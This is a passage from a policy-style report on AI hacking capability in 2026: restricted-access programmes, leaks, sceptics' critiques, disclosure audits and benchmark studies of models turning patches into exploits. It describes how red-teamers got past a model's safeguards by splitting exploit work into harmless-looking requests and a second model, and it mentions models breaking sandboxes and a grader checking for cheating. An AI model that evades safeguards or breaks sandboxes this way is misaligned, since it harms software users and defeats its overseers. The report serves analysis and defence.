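OpenAI offered broader access from the start. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes its programme, which began in February with identity checks for individuals. The company checks who is asking because the same request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code can come from its owner or an attacker. In April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it would extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

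OpenAI also reserved its most permissive models for a smaller group. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access OpenAI had in place by May. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards, verified defenders got fewer refusals, and selected users could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as authorised attacks on their own systems.

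The August version shows how much the level of access matters. OpenAI offered vetted defenders two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In tests using requests for advanced work, such as developing chains of exploits, the Red model responded to 95%, the Blue model to 2% and the ordinary public model to 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Blue may still help with routine defensive work, but a defender who needs to know whether a flaw is exploitable would get little more from it than an unverified user would get from the public model.

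Astra, released in September, was the first model that OpenAI rated as having critical hacking ability. The general version refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and OpenAI made it more cautious for accounts it considers high-risk. OpenAI opened advanced security work first to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI now take much the same approach, giving the public a powerful model with safeguards and giving verified users fewer restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that this lets AI companies help decide which defenders may use the best tools. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be a better place for such work.

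### Who is left out

Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* objects that the first programmes largely left out schools, hospitals and utilities that can't afford good defences. Some of these run old systems that have no patches. European governments were also sidelined, and asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their security. CX Today reported that financial institutions in the UK and elsewhere were frustrated because they wanted access. Organisations in poorer countries have less money, and those that want the top tier of access now depend on a review involving a foreign government.

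Anthropic's main reply is that a small organisation can benefit from the model without having access to it. A hospital runs software from companies such as Microsoft, and if those companies fix their products, the hospital gets the fixes. This is a good argument for giving big suppliers access first. It is weaker for N-days, because the hospital still has to install each patch, and attackers can study every patch that is released. A hospital that receives more patches than it can install may be worse off for a time.

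A second reply is to share what the model produces without sharing the model. Anthropic reasons in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that someone who receives only a suggested patch or an alert has little chance to steer the model towards an attack. Since August, Mythos 5 has been available to scan business customers' code and suggest repairs, and security companies are building it into products that hospitals already use. The price per unit of text has also fallen, with Mythos 5.2 at about a third of what Anthropic had set for Mythos Preview.

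Volunteer maintainers, by contrast, received warnings faster than they could deal with them, and some asked Anthropic to slow its reports so that they had time to write patches. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits for open-source security. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet scheme, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check reports, remove duplicates and write patches before the maintainers see them, according to TestingCatalog. More than 30 projects have joined, a small share of the open-source software in use.

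### Leaks and the length of the head start

Restricting access to Mythos Preview failed in at least one respect almost immediately. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small unauthorized group had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web described the group as members of a private online channel for finding out about unreleased AI models, which fits Bostrom's warning about the allure of secrets. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used previously leaked information to guess where the model was hosted. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier.

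Defenders of restriction can reply that this kind of leak is reversible. The group could use the model but apparently had no copy of it, so Anthropic could still shut the group out, as it did with all Fable 5 users in June. Nobody could withdraw a published exploit or a copied model. But the group reportedly still had access two weeks after the announcement, long enough for a criminal group to have done serious damage. Leaks also become more likely as programmes grow, so a laboratory that lets in more small organisations to make access fairer takes on more risk. The stricter login rules and limits on user numbers in Anthropic's newer tiers reduce that risk, but they disadvantage the applicants least able to meet them.

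Anthropic never expected the head start to last. OpenAI released Astra five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Astra came with safeguards, so its release did not give every criminal an unrestricted tool for writing exploits. The release of a comparable model without effective safeguards, most likely an open-weight one, will matter more. Just Security argues that safeguards can work only if every model with such abilities has them, including Chinese open models, and that this will take regulation and negotiation. The benefit of restriction is roughly the number of serious flaws that people fix, and whose patches they install, before a model without effective safeguards appears.

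## The case that the alarm is overstated or cannot be checked

The arguments for publishing capability findings and for withholding them both assume that the findings are true and describe something dangerous. Sceptics doubt this for different reasons. Some think models are improving about as fast as anyone following the field should have expected. Others object that laboratories choose which results to publish and benefit from the alarm. A third group points out that finding or exploiting a software flaw during a test is very different from harming anyone. Any of these claims could be right while the others are wrong, so each needs its own evidence.

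### Whether capabilities jumped

The trend argument comes from the AI industry. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), he told a congressional subcommittee in June that the latest models were not a sudden jump. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview then reached 93%. Earlier AI systems had also found real flaws. One found a flaw in the SQLite database in 2024, researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days with commercial models in spring 2025, and Google reported about 20 that summer.

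This evidence is stronger for programming than for hacking. Models that already score 80% on a test can gain at most 20 points, so the test cannot show a large jump. The earlier discoveries also numbered in the tens, while Anthropic reported thousands. More direct comparisons show bigger steps. Schneier on Security noted that Mythos Preview turned Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model managed two. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the trend that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured for hacking tasks. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure its limits. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench only months after Mythos Preview scored about half, which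 fits a new, faster trend better than a single jump.

Meserole still called the threat "real", warned that hospitals, water companies and local governments with thin defences were especially exposed, and asked for harder tests based on realistic attacks. He criticised policymakers for being surprised, but defenders need to prepare just as much whether or not the danger was expected.

A related criticism, that Mythos Preview was not unique, has held up well. Anthropic had estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to release a comparable model. Within weeks, AISI found that GPT-5.5 could take over its simulated corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The security company Aisle also reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public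 models, although rediscovering a published flaw is easier than finding it first. If the sceptics are right, Anthropic's restrictions gave defenders less time than the company hoped, and they have more reason to hurry.

### What laboratories choose to publish

Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, made the best-known complaint about publicity in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), which called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and criticised journalists for repeating Anthropic's claims. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic asked people to trust it without releasing the details.

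Schneier's objection about trust is stronger than his claim that Mythos was no better than its rivals. As one of his readers pointed out, he could not know that without the missing data. There was also some outside evidence against the claim. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous model. XBOW, a company that makes security-testing software, called Mythos Preview a "significant step up over all existing models" on its own benchmark. Anthropic did not produce these results, though it chose which ones to quote.

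In April, Schneier and David Lie had pointed out that Anthropic reported how often security contractors agreed with its model's severity ratings (89% of 198 cases), but not how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to do most of the work. flyingpenguin's blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that Anthropic's model card contained no count of zero-days, no list of CVEs and no false-positive rate. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, concluded that people should disregard almost everything AI companies claim until someone independent has verified it.

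Anthropic replied that its disclosure rules delay the evidence, since it normally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details. It said there were few patches in May because most deadlines had not yet passed, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The reply is a good defence of withholding details, but a poor one for withholding totals such as the false-positive rate, which wouldn't help an attacker.

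Anthropic has since published such a rate, which weakens the criticism. By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). However, the firms review the most serious findings first, so the rate may not hold for the model's raw output. The confirmed findings also include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure.

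The dashboard covers only open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot measure what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. For most of the Glasswing partners' results, the public still has to rely on Anthropic's own statements.

### The disclosure ledger

Anthropic's dashboard gives totals, and a public ledger lists each finding that the company has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has compared the two several times. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (June 2026) called the ledger "a meaningful first step" but found that it left out the only CVE Anthropic had named when it launched Glasswing. Anthropic had also not disclosed ten findings that were past its 90-day deadline.

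His September audit, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), found larger discrepancies. The dashboard reported that the software's own maintainers had patched 421 findings, but the ledger showed only 202 as fixed. The dashboard counted 462 security advisories, while the main ledger listed 82 CVEs and 77 GitHub advisories, and Anthropic's separate lists of the two contained 70 and 49. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so the dates on which it appeared to have revealed findings were misleading. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger with AI and not reviewed it properly.

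Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Anthropic reveals which project a finding concerns, and any CVE number, only when the disclosure period ends, so a flaw patched last week could count towards the dashboard's total before the ledger identifies it. But outsiders can't confirm that this accounts for the difference, and the gap has grown. In November the dashboard showed 629 patched findings, while VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 marked as fixed in the ledger.

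The discrepancies have made Glasswing's results look both smaller and larger than they were. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the 217 as the number of vulnerabilities fixed through Glasswing. That leaves out more than 400 patches on Anthropic's own dashboard and everything the partners repaired in their own software. In its November update, Anthropic lowered three totals that had been too high, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, because many findings turned out to be duplicates. The CVE that was missing in June now appears.

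These are good reasons to distrust the exact totals, but they don't suggest that Anthropic invented the flaws. Many of the entries name real products with published advisories, and Garrity himself describes AI tools as "incredibly valuable" for finding vulnerabilities. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the subject too, but anyone can redo its counts.

### From a finding to harm

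A vulnerability report can be wrong or describe a bug that is useless to an attacker, and even a working exploit is only part of an attack. Many reports can be ruled out for one of the first two reasons, as happened with curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and servers around the world.

On 6 May curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), received a report from Mythos on the project's 178,000 lines of code. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl security team accepted one and rated it low severity. Three of the others were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was a bug but not a vulnerability. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing".

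However, he also wrote that AI tools were significantly better than traditional ones at finding security flaws, and that projects that don't use them leave attackers time to find the flaws first. His test was also limited because someone else had run the scan for him and curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in existence. One scan of it is weak evidence of how Mythos would do on ordinary software.

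Later events weakened Stenberg's verdict on Mythos. After that scan, a community effort with other tools led to a release that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including one 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new scanning service reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a computer uploading data to it. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts, Stenberg called it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time, and the team brought its next release forward by two weeks.

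Even so, the team thought this flaw would be extremely difficult to exploit because several conditions have to hold at once, and it expected most attempts only to crash the program. In November the same service sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. The team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. One report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg says the made-up reports that drew complaints about AI "slop" have practically disappeared at curl since the spring. The models are still poor at distinguishing ordinary bugs from vulnerabilities.

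SecurityWeek knew of no public report of a successful attack through any curl flaw, and VulnCheck has found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. These records don't show that the flaws were harmless, because the finders told the maintainers before they told the public.

The curl case is also weaker evidence about N-days, because a vendor that releases a security patch has usually confirmed that the flaw is real. An attacker who studies the patch doesn't have to sort through false alarms, but the later obstacles remain. AISI's simulations have no defenders and begin after the attacker has got into the network, so even a model that completes them every time may fail against a real company. That part of the sceptics' case still holds, although Meserole pointed out that criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in real attacks.

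### Checking a claim before the flaws are fixed

Many of these critics want laboratories to publish more, provided others can check it. Schneier and Lie asked for independent audits and overall performance figures. Garrity wants the measurements behind each severity rating. Stenberg published the full Mythos report on curl in July, after a release with the fix came out. Several methods allow some checking before flaws are patched.

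Outside evaluators can test a model without publishing any exploits, as AISI already does. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that Anthropic expanded its programme for vetted security professionals in October, so more independent specialists can now repeat such tests. Evaluators have also begun to work inside the laboratories. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), and it can redact confidential information and ask for delays. People with this kind of access could in principle examine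 failed attempts as well as the successes a company chooses to announce.

Shared benchmarks offer another check. Two academic tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, ranked Mythos Preview first in May. Anthropic had supported the development of both tests, so their results would be more convincing alongside those from a test that no laboratory had helped build.

Cryptographic commitments, like the hashes Anthropic published in April, let a laboratory prove later what it knew earlier. Each hash in the ledger covers a finding's description, location, severity ratings and steps for reproducing the flaw, and the ledger had 7,349 entries by November. Anthropic promises in *About this dashboard* (2026) never to remove a hash, so if a finding turns out to be wrong, the company has to mark it as withdrawn instead of quietly dropping it.

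A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real. It also doesn't fully prove the commitment date, because the date in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. Outsiders could solve this by saving dated copies of the ledger, or Anthropic could submit each new hash to an independent timestamping service.

A complete ledger would list every candidate the model produced, including the rejected ones, along with the cost of the search and the reason for each withdrawal. Anthropic's ledger covers about a fifth of its 37,966 open-source candidates and none of the flaws that partners found in their own products. Partners could publish totals for those products without describing any unpatched flaw, but Anthropic's May update gave individual figures for only a few partners, such as Mozilla and Cloudflare.

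## How far AI speeds up turning a patch into an exploit

If AI models can write exploits, defenders can no longer count on a shortage of people with that skill. Anthropic's N-day study of June 2026 is the most direct measurement of what the models can do. Xiao and colleagues gave them real patches for Firefox and Windows and recorded how many they turned into attacks, how quickly and at what cost. Academic researchers have run related tests since 2024, but the tasks differ so much that the success rates are easy to misread.

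### What the models received and what counted as success

The Firefox part of the study used 18 patches for SpiderMonkey, the engine that runs JavaScript and the most common entry point in attacks on browsers. Mozilla shipped the patches in February and March 2026. Each model worked in an isolated Linux environment with a command line and a text editor but no internet connection. It received the lines of code that the patch changed, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and runnable copies of the engine from before and after the patch. Xiao and colleagues withheld the advisory, the original bug report, and the test that Mozilla's developers had written to check the fix. That test could have shown the model how to trigger the flaw.

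The Windows part was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. It covered 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, all from January and February 2026, too recent to appear in any tested model's training data. The models received the program files from before and after each patch, a rough reconstruction of the old code, a list of the functions that had changed and Microsoft's short public advisory. An attacker could have assembled all of this on the day the patch came out. The models could also try their code on a running copy of Windows Server 2025, which the team had configured to crash as soon as a memory error occurred.

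Xiao and colleagues counted proofs of concept and exploits separately because an attacker who can cause a crash needs further skill to take control, by turning the memory error into a way to read and change memory of their choice. A Firefox exploit counted only if it read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code in the engine cannot normally reach and failed on the patched version. On Windows, a proof of concept had to crash the whole machine, and an exploit had to raise an ordinary user's access to that of SYSTEM, the account with full control of the computer. A separate AI grader reran the Windows attacks and checked for cheating, such as tampering with the command that reports which account is in use.

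### Results on Firefox and Windows

Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 14 of the 18 Firefox patches and working exploits for 8. Opus 4.8, the strongest public model in the test, produced proofs of concept for 11 and working exploits for 2. Opus 4.5, an older public model, had produced only two proofs of concept, so the public models were catching up quickly at triggering flaws, though they still rarely produced working exploits.

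Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept in about 12 minutes, 13 within 40 minutes, and the last in about three hours. It produced its first full exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The model must have been working on all the patches at once, since 13 proofs of concept could not have arrived one after another in 40 minutes when the fastest took 12. An attacker wanting an exploit for a single patch would therefore have waited between about one and 12 hours, if the attempt worked at all.

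The team also ran three of the models 50 times on each Firefox flaw to see how consistently they could trigger it. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 and the older Opus 4.6 did so on only one. An attacker with a consistent model can run it once instead of paying for repeated attempts that might all fail.

On Windows, Mythos Preview crashed the machine through 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash took 31 minutes and all 18 took less than six hours, for about $2,200 in usage fees. It gained full control through eight flaws, for $15,700. The slowest of these exploits took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. Opus 4.8 crashed the machine through 15 flaws and built several parts of an exploit but never combined them into a working one.

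The lack of source code for Windows made surprisingly little difference. Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the Firefox flaws and 38% of the Windows ones. The two sets of flaws are too different to show that Windows is nearly as easy to attack, but vendors of closed software shouldn't expect keeping their code secret to give customers weeks of extra time to install patches.

Mythos Preview's Windows crashes cost about $120 each on average, while its full exploits cost nearly $2,000 each, because taking control of a machine is much harder than crashing it. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few months earlier, Anthropic had spent about $4,000 on hundreds of attempts to exploit Firefox flaws and got two working exploits. That is also about $2,000 per exploit, but by June the same amount could buy full control of a Windows machine without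 access to the source code.

### Limits of the study

Nobody timed human experts on the same patches, so the study doesn't give a speed-up factor. Xiao and colleagues compared their results with how long it took for past vulnerabilities to be exploited, including a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 known vulnerabilities took a month or more. Such intervals can include weeks in which nobody was working on the flaw, so dividing a month by an hour would greatly exaggerate the speed-up. It is safer to say that a model, when it succeeded, took less than a day to do a task that people used to measure in weeks of expert work.

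The published times are the fastest of three attempts. This is a fair measure of how long an attacker would wait, since they can run three attempts in parallel and use the first that works. It is less informative about how often a single attempt succeeds, and the attacker has to pay for all three.

The models worked from patches already identified as security fixes. An attacker watching Mozilla's public code for unreleased fixes would first have to pick them out from ordinary changes, and might not have a severity rating to help. Xiao and colleagues point out that Mythos Preview's first exploit would have been ready 18 days before Mozilla released the corresponding Firefox update, but an attacker would need to spot the right change quickly to get all 18 days. Identifying security fixes is less of a problem for Windows, because Microsoft announces which flaws its patches repair.

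The study also tested only part of a real attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine running on its own. In the full browser, the attacker would still be confined to a restricted process and would need a second flaw to get out. All the Windows flaws were local, meaning the attacker must already be able to run programs on the computer, for instance after tricking an employee into opening a malicious file. The study left out finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

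Anthropic also switched off its safeguards, so the results show what the models can do without them. This is the right choice for judging what happens when a model leaks or a rival releases an unprotected one, but it means the figures for Opus 4.8 overstate what ordinary users could do with it in June.

The study's results do not fully support some of its conclusions. Xiao and colleagues wrote that one person could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars, with "no specialized expertise". But Mythos Preview exploited fewer than half of the patches it was given, the Windows exploits cost $15,700, and security specialists had built the environment the models worked in. An engineer with no background in writing exploits could probably build a similar environment, perhaps with a model's help, but the researchers did not test whether a novice could.

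### Why earlier success rates differ so much

In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues reported that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could exploit 87% of a set of disclosed vulnerabilities when it had their descriptions, but the set was only 15, so that means 13 successes. It included flaws in container software and Python packages, many of which are far easier to exploit than a modern browser engine, so the result is hard to compare with Mythos Preview's success rate on Firefox, which was about half as high. The agent also had web search, according to Chen and colleagues, so it may have found useful instructions that other people had written. The result is still historically important because it showed that a general-purpose model could carry out some real attacks when told what was wrong with the software.

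Later researchers used larger samples. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested CVE-GENIE, a system they built to create test data for security research. Starting from a vulnerability's CVE entry, several AI agents collect the source code, patch and advisories, rebuild the vulnerable software, and write an exploit and a program to check it. The system reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 each. They covered 267 projects and 22 programming languages. Some advisories already contained a proof of concept, which the agents could use. Without the surrounding system, OpenAI's o3 model could not complete the whole process for any vulnerability, so dividing the work between agents made a large difference.

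A third study, *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), came closer to patch diffing. It gave an agent the patch for a flaw in the Linux kernel and no other information about the flaw, along with the kernel's source code, a test machine and debugging tools. The 100 flaws came from a Google reward programme in which researchers demonstrate working exploits, so all were known to be exploitable. The agent succeeded if it caused a crash, and did not have to gain control of anything. Using GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, it triggered 56 of the flaws in one run and 64 after the researchers repeated the failures. The average attempt, counting failures, took 19 minutes and cost about $4. The agent also succeeded on more than half of the flaws reported after the model's training data ended, so it wasn't merely recalling published attacks.

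This study also allows a comparison with people. Ullah and colleagues cite an older project in which 43 security experts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or about ten hours per flaw. The agent, at 19 minutes, was about 30 times faster. This ratio is only a rough indication, because the agent worked on different flaws and failed on many of them. But unlike the historical intervals, it compares working time with working time.

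Web applications were harder for AI agents to exploit. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 agents on three vulnerabilities, then the best three agents on 80. The agents did reasonably well on flaws in simple software libraries but consistently failed on services with several components, such as an application that also needs a database and user accounts. They could often run their attack code but could not get the service into the state in which the flaw appears. When the researchers left out some of the login information, performance fell by more than a third.

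| Study | What the model received | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Description of the flaw, with web search | A successful attack in a hand-built environment | 13 of 15 |
| Ullah and colleagues | CVE entry, source code and any available patch or advisory | An exploit that passed the system's own check | 428 of 841 |
| Pu and colleagues | Patch and source code | A crash of the Linux kernel | 56 of 100 in one run |
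| Liu and colleagues | Vulnerability report | Triggering the flaw in a rebuilt web application | Consistent failure on multi-component services |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | Patch, severity rating and runnable copies | Reading a secret from outside the JavaScript engine | 8 of 18 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Program files and advisory, without source code | Full control of the machine from an ordinary account | 8 of 21 |

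These results come from different tests, so they don't show that models got worse after 2024. Researchers set harder tasks as models improved, and "exploit" means different things in different studies. Chen and colleagues, for instance, asked models to draft exploits and had another model score the drafts against a list of criteria, without running them. The samples also differ. Google's reward programme excludes flaws that nobody can exploit, whereas a vendor's monthly patches include many of them. Only tests in which several models attempt the same task under the same rules can show progress.

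### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

ExploitBench and ExploitGym make such comparisons possible. In ExploitBench, a model receives a vulnerable version of Chrome's V8 engine and the patch that fixes it, and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit. Sixteen checks measure its progress, from reaching the flawed code, through crashing the engine and controlling some of its memory, to running any code the attacker likes. The benchmark can therefore distinguish a model that crashes the engine from one that almost takes it over, which a pass-or-fail score could not do.

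To stop models cheating, the higher checks repeat each attack several times with the contents of memory in different places, so an exploit that relies on one memorised address will fail. Cheng and colleagues reported that every model they tested could reach or trigger the flaws, but models before Opus 4.6 got little further. The next big obstacle was V8's sandbox, which keeps a flaw in the engine from affecting other memory. Only Mythos Preview could reliably get past it.

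Some of Mythos Preview's exploits were also good by professional standards. For one flaw, the public exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. That reliability is valuable because attackers often get only one chance before a failed attempt alerts the target. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had discussed the approach Mythos Preview used with someone who had written a public exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. This is a single example, but it weakens the assumption that exploits written by AI will always be crude.

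ExploitGym covers more kinds of software, including V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source programs. The model receives the source code and an input that already triggers the flaw. It must turn that crash into a way to run unauthorized code, then use it to fetch a secret. ExploitGym therefore measures how well models build an exploit from a known flaw, but not how well they find the flaw by patch diffing. In the basic set-up, models have two hours and several standard protections are switched off.

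Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks (about 17%), while Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 tasks. In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview obtained the secret by exploiting a different flaw from the one it had been given. The benchmark doesn't count these as successes, although they would be just as useful to an attacker. The success rate is low for a test that supplies the crash and removes some of the defences. This suggests that the Firefox and Windows results in the N-day study would not carry over to every kind of software.

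### Models released since June

The models available in December 2026 are considerably better. Anthropic described Mythos 5, released in June, as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at exploit development and related skills. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, gained full control of V8 in 222 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, according to Anthropic's safety report. GPT-6 Astra did better, with a perfect score. Both results come from the models' developers, and Anthropic warns that its own may not be comparable with public entries because it switched off the model's safeguards.

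Mythos 5.1 also wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on an older Firefox test that Anthropic developed with Mozilla. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 and Opus 5, a cheaper model, in 131. These figures are less impressive than they look because many attempts can exploit the same flaw. The model sees crashes from 50 categories and can pick one that seems promising. Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used the same two flaws, according to the Anthropic report summarized in *Section 3*. When Anthropic removed those two, the share of attempts that ended in a full exploit fell from 72.4% to 4.4%.

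The same problem affects a figure that both critics and supporters have repeated, the 181 usable attacks on Firefox that Schneier on Security cited. This matches the 72.4% success rate if Anthropic made 250 attempts with Mythos Preview, as it did with Mythos 5.1. The 181 are successful attempts, mostly at the same two flaws, rather than attacks on 181 different flaws. The N-day study avoids this problem by counting each flaw only once.

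Another of Anthropic's tests suggests how much a patch helps. The model receives an up-to-date open-source program and a place to start testing it, but no information about any flaw. Mythos 5.1 caused some kind of memory error in 78.7% of attempts, slightly less often than Mythos 5. But it took control of what the program does next, the highest grade in the test, on only 17 of roughly 830 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. These results are not directly comparable with the ExploitBench result because the tests use different software. But models seem to have recently improved faster at exploiting flaws than at finding them, and an attacker who starts with a patch does not need to find the flaw.

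The headline result for Mythos 5.2, released in November, is about finding flaws. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. A Mozilla engineer said it had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in scans of Firefox. A model that finds flaws so much better is unlikely to be worse at exploiting them, but the size of any improvement is uncertain. How well GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 write exploits is also uncertain, and any estimate has to extrapolate partly from older models.

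Open-weight models matter more for attackers, who can remove the safeguards. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the AI Security Institute's earlier ones, according to the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi, published the model's weights in November. That is at the early end of the range Cheng and colleagues forecast for wide availability, which suggests their forecast was about right.

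However, the simulated networks test a whole sequence of attack steps, and a model can do well on them without being equally good at writing exploits for a hardened browser. Kimi also did less well on a test of web applications without access to the source code, solving 12 of 100 exercises in BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, compared with 22 for Opus 5, the best model tested. BB Arena sells similar exercises as training data, so it benefits if models do badly on them. But its results, like those of Liu and colleagues a year earlier, suggest that live web services are still hard for AI agents.

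### Whether safeguards keep exploit writing out of reach

Because Fable passes blocked hacking requests to Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 was no better than Opus 4.8 at such work. In the N-day study, Opus 4.8 wrote two Firefox exploits and no Windows ones. Even this result overstates what an attacker could do with the model, because its safeguards were off during the study.

Trajectory Labs, one of the outside testers Anthropic hired to try to get around Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one by dividing the work into requests that looked harmless and using a second, weaker model for the parts that turned the results into an attack. This took a lot of manual work, and Anthropic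 expects that weaker models could have achieved much the same without help.

The safeguards therefore seem to remove most of the speed-up for someone who depends on Fable, but they don't affect anyone who has downloaded a capable open-weight model. In June, it was reasonable to say that exploit writing at Mythos Preview's level was available only to vetted users and people who had gained access without being vetted. That claim has been much harder to defend since November, though Kimi's results on network attacks are only indirect evidence that it can write exploits as well as Mythos Preview could.

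### The steps that have become cheap and the ones that still limit an attack

Finding the flaw behind a patch and triggering it has become very cheap. Late-2025 models could do this for more than half of a set of exploitable Linux kernel flaws at about $4 per attempt. For some flaws, an attacker then has almost nothing left to do. If a web application forgets to check whether a user has permission to see a document, anyone who triggers the flaw gets the document. The memory flaws in the N-day study, ExploitBench and ExploitGym take much more work to exploit after triggering them has crashed the program, so these tests may overstate how much time defenders have when the flaw is a simple mistake in an application's rules.

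Full exploits for well-protected software have become affordable, but models can't yet produce them for every patch. At the lower prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a Windows exploit would cost about $650 instead of $2,000 if it still required the same amount of text. An attacker would pay this once and could then use the exploit on any unpatched machine. In June, Mythos Preview wrote exploits for fewer than half of the patches, but an attacker can try all of a month's patches and use whichever exploits work, while defenders don't know in advance which patches those will be.

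The remaining steps take effort for each target. The attacker has to find a machine running the right version of the software, get an initial foothold if the flaw is local, adapt the exploit to the organisation's setup, and avoid triggering alarms. AI models are getting better at these steps too, but neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. These steps give little protection to an organisation with an unpatched web server that anyone on the internet can reach, and considerably more to one that keeps its unpatched machines behind a firewall and has staff watching for intruders.

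## Whether attackers are exploiting known vulnerabilities faster

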